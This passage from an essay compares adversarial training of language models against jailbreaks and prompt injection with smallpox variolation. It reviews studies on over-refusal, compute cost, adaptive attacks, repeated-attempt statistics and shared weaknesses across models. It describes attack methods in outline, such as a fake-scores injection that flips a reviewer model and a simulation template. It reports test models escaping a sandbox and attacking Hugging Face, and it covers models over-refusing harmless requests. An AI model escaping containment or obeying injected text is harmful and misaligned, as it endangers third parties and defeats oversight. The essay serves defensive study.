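Llama-3 also became worse at refusing real attacks. It refused 83 per cent of 289 attacks before SecAlign training and 27 per cent after. Li and Zhao think the defended models reacted to suspicious words and so let through attacks without them. Forgetting may also have contributed, because some of these attacks were jailbreaks, which SecAlign's training doesn't cover.

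Extra refusal training can have the same side effect. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) found that this training substantially increased refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training models to work out what the user wants before answering made them refuse fewer of these requests than the original models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) found that Self-RedTeam, the self-play method described earlier, often lowered general ability and made models refuse more harmless requests. The paper's own method kept general ability close to the original model's.

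*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared the protection that defences gave with the false refusals they caused. It tested defences added around a Qwen model, so the figures are only a rough guide to training. A simple reminder to behave responsibly cut the attack success rate by 11.7 points for each extra percentage point of harmless requests refused. The strongest defence, which had several layers, cut it by only 2.9 points for each. These are averages over each whole defence, so the last gains in protection probably caused more false refusals per point than these figures suggest.

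Almost all these comparisons come from researchers presenting their own method as less damaging to a model's abilities, which gives them a reason to make older methods look worse. The losses are real, but they vary too much between methods to support a general figure like Jurin's one in fifty. Some training seems to have caused little or no loss. OpenAI found no loss of ability in GPT-5.6, and Shah and colleagues found that most of their models stayed about as capable as before.

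### What robustness costs in computing

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how the cost changes with model size. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email was spam, because these make it clear when an attack has worked. The attacks added a short string of tokens, usually to the end of the text.

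In each round of adversarial training, the program made 200 new attacks on the current model and added them to a pool. It then trained the model on 1,000 examples, a mix of ordinary texts and attacks from the pool. The program gradually strengthened the attacks over the rounds. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90 per cent to under 20 within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

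Size alone did not reliably protect a model. On the spam task, a Pythia model was easier to attack than one a fiftieth of its size. Larger models learned from fewer attacks, but each round of training took more computing, so they needed more in total to reach the same robustness. They were also better at handling attacks in a new position. When the attack string appeared nine tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, and more than small models did. When it came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it.

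Adversarial training took little computing compared with building the model. On the spam task, using 0.001 per cent of the computing that went into a Pythia model's original training cut one attack's success rate from 50 per cent to under 10 per cent. Adversarial training can take much more computing when the attacker also has to learn, as with OpenAI's GPT-Red.

To see who gains more from extra computing, let $D$ be the amount spent on adversarial training and $A$ the amount an attacker must spend on one text to succeed 2 per cent of the time. Howe and colleagues found roughly that

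$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1,$$

for each size of model. If $s$ were one half, for example, doubling $D$ would raise $A$ by only 41 per cent. An attacker who had also doubled his budget would then succeed more often than before. At a fixed model size, attackers therefore gain more when both sides double their spending.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew larger. If the trend continued, defence would eventually take less compute than attack, but that extrapolates a long way from results on small classifiers. The attacks also took a lot of compute to generate. Training on attacks that alter embeddings or activations, which take less, might shift the balance toward the defender.

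### Harm to other people

A program that writes good attacks for training would also be useful to a criminal. GPT-Red, for example, could break nearly every model it trained against. OpenAI therefore uses it only internally and keeps it separate from the models it releases, but someone could still steal it.

If the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 leaked, it would resist most of them, but products still running on older models would be vulnerable. This is the closest parallel to contagion from variolation, in which a patient who ended up safe gave smallpox to the neighbours. Attacks written for one model often fail on another, which would limit the damage somewhat.

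Researchers also publish attacks. Li and Zhao acknowledge that their work could help attackers, but argue that the weaknesses already exist and that developers need to know about them. This is a good argument when a developer can update the model for everyone, but a weaker one when users have downloaded the model, because nobody can make them install a safer version.

Harm can also occur without a leak. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* says the company ran them without safety filters, in an environment supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scientific American reports that one of the two was GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model trained to resist other people's attacks can still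 carry out attacks.

OpenAI has also described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that led to 19 incidents, two of them involving the same model. The institute intended the agents to attack only simulated networks, but it had given them live internet access and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Both were tests of hacking skill, not adversarial training, but a developer who builds a strong attacker for training must contain it just as carefully.

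Variolation itself made patients infectious, but adversarial training doesn't make the defended model spread attacks. The danger comes from the attacking model and the stored attacks, which the developer can lock away or delete. But a stolen attacking model stays dangerous for as long as there are models it can break, whereas a patient stopped being infectious within weeks. Neighbours who caught smallpox and survived were also immune afterwards, while falling for an attack doesn't make a model any more resistant.

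### False assurance

Training can hide a fault on the inputs a developer tests without removing it. If the test inputs resemble the training inputs, the model scores equally well whether the fault is gone or only hidden.

Chen and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign training protected Llama-3.3-70B much less against an adaptive attack than against fixed injections. On a set of simple instructions, fixed injections succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time before training and 0.5 per cent afterwards. An adaptive attack that used the model's weights succeeded 98.1 per cent of the time before training and 47.1 per cent afterwards. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (Asokan, 2026) describes the same pattern across existing defences. For defences placed around a model, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive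 Jailbreak Attack* found that testing with a fixed set of prompts overstated protection about threefold, compared with testing against an attacker who had ten attempts.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the training roughly halved the adaptive attack's success rate. The harm comes from what people do after seeing the 0.5 per cent score. Suppose a company would never have let the undefended model both read strangers' emails and make payments. Reassured by the score, it now allows both, and an adaptive attacker succeeds almost half the time. The company's customers are worse off than before, even though the model is more robust. Forbes's young patients were in a similar position when their doctors took a perfect pustule as proof of protection, although at least one patient could still catch smallpox.

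### Going back to an earlier copy

If training damages a model, the developer can return to an earlier copy. Howe and colleagues saved a copy after every round of training. Dhouib and colleagues stopped the Meta-SecAlign recipe after 313 steps because more training lowered the attack success rate further but damaged the model's abilities. Chen and colleagues' training keeps its changes separate from the original weights, so a developer can apply them at partial strength to get a model between the undefended and fully defended versions.

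Restoring an earlier copy of a model also restores its weaknesses, and it can't undo harm that the damaged model has already done to users or recall an attack that has leaked. But if a developer tests the model before releasing it, a failed attempt uses up only time and computing. Variolation couldn't be reversed, and six of Zabdiel Boylston's patients in Boston died.

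## Where does the comparison with immunity hold, and where does it fail?

In both variolation and adversarial training, someone accepts a controlled attack now to be safer from uncontrolled ones later. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the kind of attacker faced later and how the defence responds.

| Feature | Variolation and immunity | Adversarial training | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
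| Exposure | At a chosen time, with a chosen dose | Before release, with chosen attacks | Yes |
| Price in advance | Illness and some deaths | Computing, lost ability, over-refusal | Mostly, but a developer can discard a damaged model |
| Range of protection | Smallpox and its close relatives | Attacks like those in training | Yes, but often narrower for models |
| What exposure must produce | A response beyond the skin | A change in the weights that teaches the right lesson | Yes |
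| Harmless things treated as threats | Autoimmune disease | Over-refusal | Loosely |
| Opponent | A virus that changed little | People and programs looking for gaps | No |
| Upkeep | The body keeps replacing its cells | The weights stay fixed until someone retrains the model | No |
| Variety | Every immune system is different | Every copy of a model is the same | No |
| Protection of others | Immune people slow the spread | A robust model rarely protects another model | Rarely |

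### What the two have in common

A developer can train a model before anyone relies on it, much as a variolator could wait until a child was healthy. Both must accept the harm the procedure can do before they know whether the protection will be needed, so d'Alembert's objection applies to models too. An agent that completes fewer ordinary tasks after adversarial training is less useful from its first day, while the attacks it would have fallen for without the training may come much later or never.

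Immunity and adversarial training both protect best against threats that are the same as, or close to, those already encountered, but a model's protection can cover a far narrower range. Vaccines made from relatives of the smallpox virus still worked against smallpox after almost two centuries of use, whereas KataGo lost to a slightly different version of an attack it had trained on.

Exposure alone does not guarantee protection for either people or models. Some of Forbes's patients had live smallpox in their arms and were still not immune. A red team can attack a model repeatedly without changing its weights, and even training can teach the model the wrong rule. SecAlign, for example, taught a model to ignore whichever instruction came last. The only way to know whether protection has developed is to test for it. Doctors variolated vaccinated people to see whether they would fall ill, and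 a developer can test the finished model against a newly trained attacker.

The comparison between over-refusal and autoimmune disease is looser. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) describes autoimmune disease as the immune system confusing the body's own material with foreign material. A model that refuses to explain how to "kill a process" makes a similar mistake, but usually because of poorly chosen training examples, which the developer can replace.

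### Attackers who can try again

A variolated woman who resisted smallpox in March would have met much the same virus in April, and the first exposure might even have renewed her immunity. But an attacker who fails against a model can learn from the failure and try again at once, and the failed attempt does not make the model any stronger.

Even blind repetition can work. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 only 0.05 per cent of the time. If every try has the same chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

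$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.05 per cent chance of success ($p$), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39 per cent for 1,000 attempts and 99.3 per cent for 10,000. It is also hard to show by testing that a model's failure rate is below 0.05 per cent. Willison (2026), writing about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, warned that this was no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. It isn't quite a guarantee against an equally sophisticated one either, because an assistant with a failure rate of 0.05 per cent would withstand 6,000 independent attempts about one time in twenty.

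Real tries are not independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, which makes repetition less effective than the formula predicts. Suppose that attacks succeed on 5 per cent of tries in one scenario out of a hundred and never succeed in the other 99. The average success rate is still 0.05 per cent, but even 10,000 tries at one randomly chosen scenario have only a 1 per cent chance of producing a success.

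Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by giving each harmful request its own chance of success. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of tries $N$ at each request, the share of requests that the attacker has broken is then roughly

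$$1-c\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ depend on the model, the attack and the requests. Each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor, $10^{-\alpha}$, so that share falls much more slowly than under the independent formula. Using 100 tries at each request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries to within 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points.

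Published tests show the same slowdown. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections broke Opus 4.5 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If attempts were independent, the figures would be 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 100. In tests of the newer Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If they had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have been breached at least once, but only 13 were. The slowdown is reassuring for someone guarding one particular secret, but less so if the attacker will accept any of many targets and can move on from the hard ones.

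Learning has the opposite effect, because a failed attempt can make the attacker's next one more likely to succeed. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another, and themselves, in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier answers, while the defender began each round with no memory of earlier ones. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0 to 1 per cent of battles, depending on the defender. By the fifteenth, they had succeeded in 7.9 per cent of battles against Opus, 9.5 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent against Gemini.

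Repetition alone doesn't explain this rise. Over all 945 battles, the attackers won three in the first round and 32 in the next two. If their chances had stayed the same, each later round should have brought no more wins than the first, apart from luck. Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of learning directly in three of the scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those who couldn't won none of 36, although both groups had 15 tries.

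In one battle, Gemini played a conference reviewer who had to reject a paper because its scores were too low. In the twelfth round, the attacker added a section of supposedly corrected scores to the authors' reply, and Gemini accepted the paper.

Feedback does not help every attacker, and the benefit depends on how well the attacker uses it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports early experiments in which an attacker that learned from its failures over ten turns did worse than one that repeated its first turn.

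### Limiting the attempts

A developer can also limit the number of tries. At 0.05 per cent per try, an attacker with 20 tries has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. Detection can help even without a fixed limit. If each failed try has a 1 per cent chance of getting the attacker permanently banned, a ban is about 20 times as likely as a success on any given try, so the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is just under 5 per cent. Attackers can get round these measures by opening more accounts. Fifty accounts with 20 tries each bring the total back to 1,000, unless the developer notices that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

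Such limits do little against an injection on a public web page, because each attempt occurs when a victim's own agent reads the page, and each user's account shows only one attempt. As Anthropic points out, a single planted text can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.05 per cent chance of obeying, five will obey on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

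### What computer immunology found

In the 1990s, Forrest and colleagues tried to imitate the immune system with a detector that learned how a program normally behaves instead of what attacks look like. During ordinary use, it stored every sequence of six consecutive system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. It later flagged any sequence it had not stored. For a widely used email program, 891 sequences were enough to describe normal behaviour. During several common intrusions, 1 to 20 per cent of the sequences were unfamiliar.

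Such a detector can flag an attack that nobody has seen before, which is difficult for a model trained on a list of attacks. The body prepares T cells in a similar way, destroying new ones that bind its own proteins so that the survivors react mainly to foreign material.

Steven Hofmeyr used this process to monitor traffic among 50 computers. *Security, immunology, and health* (Udell, 2002) reports that he generated random detectors, discarded those that matched normal traffic, and gave the rest limited lifetimes so that new ones kept replacing them. This turnover may close gaps in the defence without anyone intervening, whereas someone has to retrain a model to close a gap in its weights. Defences like AgentAntibody add records during use but don't change the weights of the model they protect. One advantage of fixed weights is that they don't decline with age as T cells do.

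Attackers who studied the system-call detector caused its main setback. *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2007) describes mimicry attacks, in which an intruder does harm using only sequences of calls that look normal. Detectors designed to resist these attacks generally caught fewer attacks overall, raised more false alarms, or both. Adversarial training faces the same problem, because a defence that works against existing attacks gives attackers a reason to find out what it misses.

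Somayaji, who had helped develop the original detector, concluded that researchers had borrowed very few ideas from biology and that the finished systems often no longer reflected the biology. He also noted that a body can lose thousands of cells with little effect, while one corrupted bit can crash a computer.

Forrest and colleagues thought the most important difference was that immune systems don't have to protect secrets. This matters a good deal for AI agents, because even a strong response can't take back a password that an agent has already sent to a stranger. That harm is done within seconds, whereas smallpox developed slowly enough for immune memory to prevent death even after infection.

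### Every copy has the same weakness

People's immune systems differ, so a virus that infects one person easily may have more trouble with the next, but copies of a program don't differ in this way. *Risks of Monoculture*, an essay on identical software, cites the Blaster worm, which exploited a single flaw in Windows in August 2003 and infected more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month. The essay adds that biological attackers find their targets at random, while widely used software attracts attackers because one flaw gives them so many victims.

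One response was to make the copies differ by randomising parts of the program, as Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) proposed in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*. Many attacks work only if the attacker knows where the program keeps its code and data in memory. If each computer arranges them differently, the program still works, but an attack written for one computer will usually fail on another. Somayaji reports that Windows and many versions of Linux adopted a form of this. It was probably the field's most useful result, although he notes that the method isn't biological.

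Nobody has an equally easy way to give copies of a language model different weaknesses. Training each customer's copy slightly differently would do this, but it could make some copies much worse, so a developer would have to test every one. Even the random seed made a large difference in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

Jain and colleagues measured how far models share weaknesses by replaying 62 successful attack sequences, three times against each of their three models. The sequences succeeded in 67 per cent of trials on the model they had originally broken, but in only 12 per cent on the other two. Switching models therefore reduced the attacks' success rate on average, but not always. Sequences that had broken GPT-5.4 also broke Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had broken Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

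A much larger test found a similar imbalance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust. A sample of 44 attacks that had broken it had success rates of 44 to 81 per cent on the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models.

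Contestants could adapt a successful attack on one model for use on another, so these figures may overstate how much the models have in common. But the figures suggest that switching models protects mainly against weaker attacks. Bain, Faatz and colleagues noticed a similar limit in older software, where different computer systems relied on the same internet protocols and so had a common point of failure. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that language models may have a common weakness in their training to follow instructions.

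Identical copies of a model are also much easier to repair. Vaccinators had to reach people one at a time, but a developer who retrains a model on its own servers can protect all its users the same day.

### Does a robust model protect its neighbours?

Vaccination can produce herd immunity, in which people who are not immune are safer because the immune people around them don't pass on the virus. Jailbreaks and most prompt injections don't spread from one model to another, so one model's resistance doesn't protect a weaker model elsewhere. It might even put the weaker model at greater risk if attackers look for an easier target.

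The exception is an injection that makes an agent forward it, for example by email. Suppose each hijacked agent forwards the injection to 20 others. If 3 per cent of them obey, each hijacking leads to 0.6 more on average, and the outbreak dies out. If 10 per cent obey, each hijacking leads to two more, and the outbreak grows. Robust agents would then protect weaker ones, much as immune people protect those without immunity. Dziemian and colleagues cite research on self-spreading injections, but their own contest tested attacks on single agents.

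### Is influenza a better model?

Someone might reply that influenza is a better comparison than smallpox. Influenza viruses keep changing, and manufacturers update the vaccine to match. On this view, a developer should expect to retrain a model regularly, and having to do so is no more a failure than needing another flu vaccine.

If influenza is the right comparison, a fixed defence should gradually lose effectiveness, and training on recent attacks should restore it. Detectors have behaved this way. Piet and colleagues' fixed detector missed more jailbreaks as attackers changed their methods, and monthly retraining kept a malware detector more accurate.

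The comparison is much weaker when the attacker targets a particular model. In Jain and colleagues' battles, attackers went from winning almost none to winning 8 to 17 per cent within 15 rounds. A developer who retrains once a season, or even once a week, can't respond in time.

Defenders of the influenza model could argue that evolution is also a kind of search, since a population of viruses can find gaps in people's immunity. Somayaji similarly points out that pathogens that survive an immune response reproduce, and that bacteria can do so every 20 minutes, while people take about 20 years. But viral mutations arise regardless of which antibodies a particular person has, and a successful variant must still infect cells and spread between people. An attacker can read one model's answers and change the prompt accordingly, and the prompt has to work only on that model.

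The comparison with influenza also doesn't cover a model's fixed weights or its identical copies. A person who recovers from a new strain usually has some immunity to it afterwards, even without a vaccine. A new attack that works on a model will keep working until somebody changes the model or its safeguards.

The comparison with influenza could even lead a developer to train on the wrong attacks. New strains often replace old ones, so a seasonal vaccine can concentrate on those that health authorities expect to circulate. But old jailbreaks remain available, because anyone can copy one from a web page years later. If a developer trained a model only on this year's attacks, it might lose its resistance to earlier ones, as Dai and colleagues' image classifier did.
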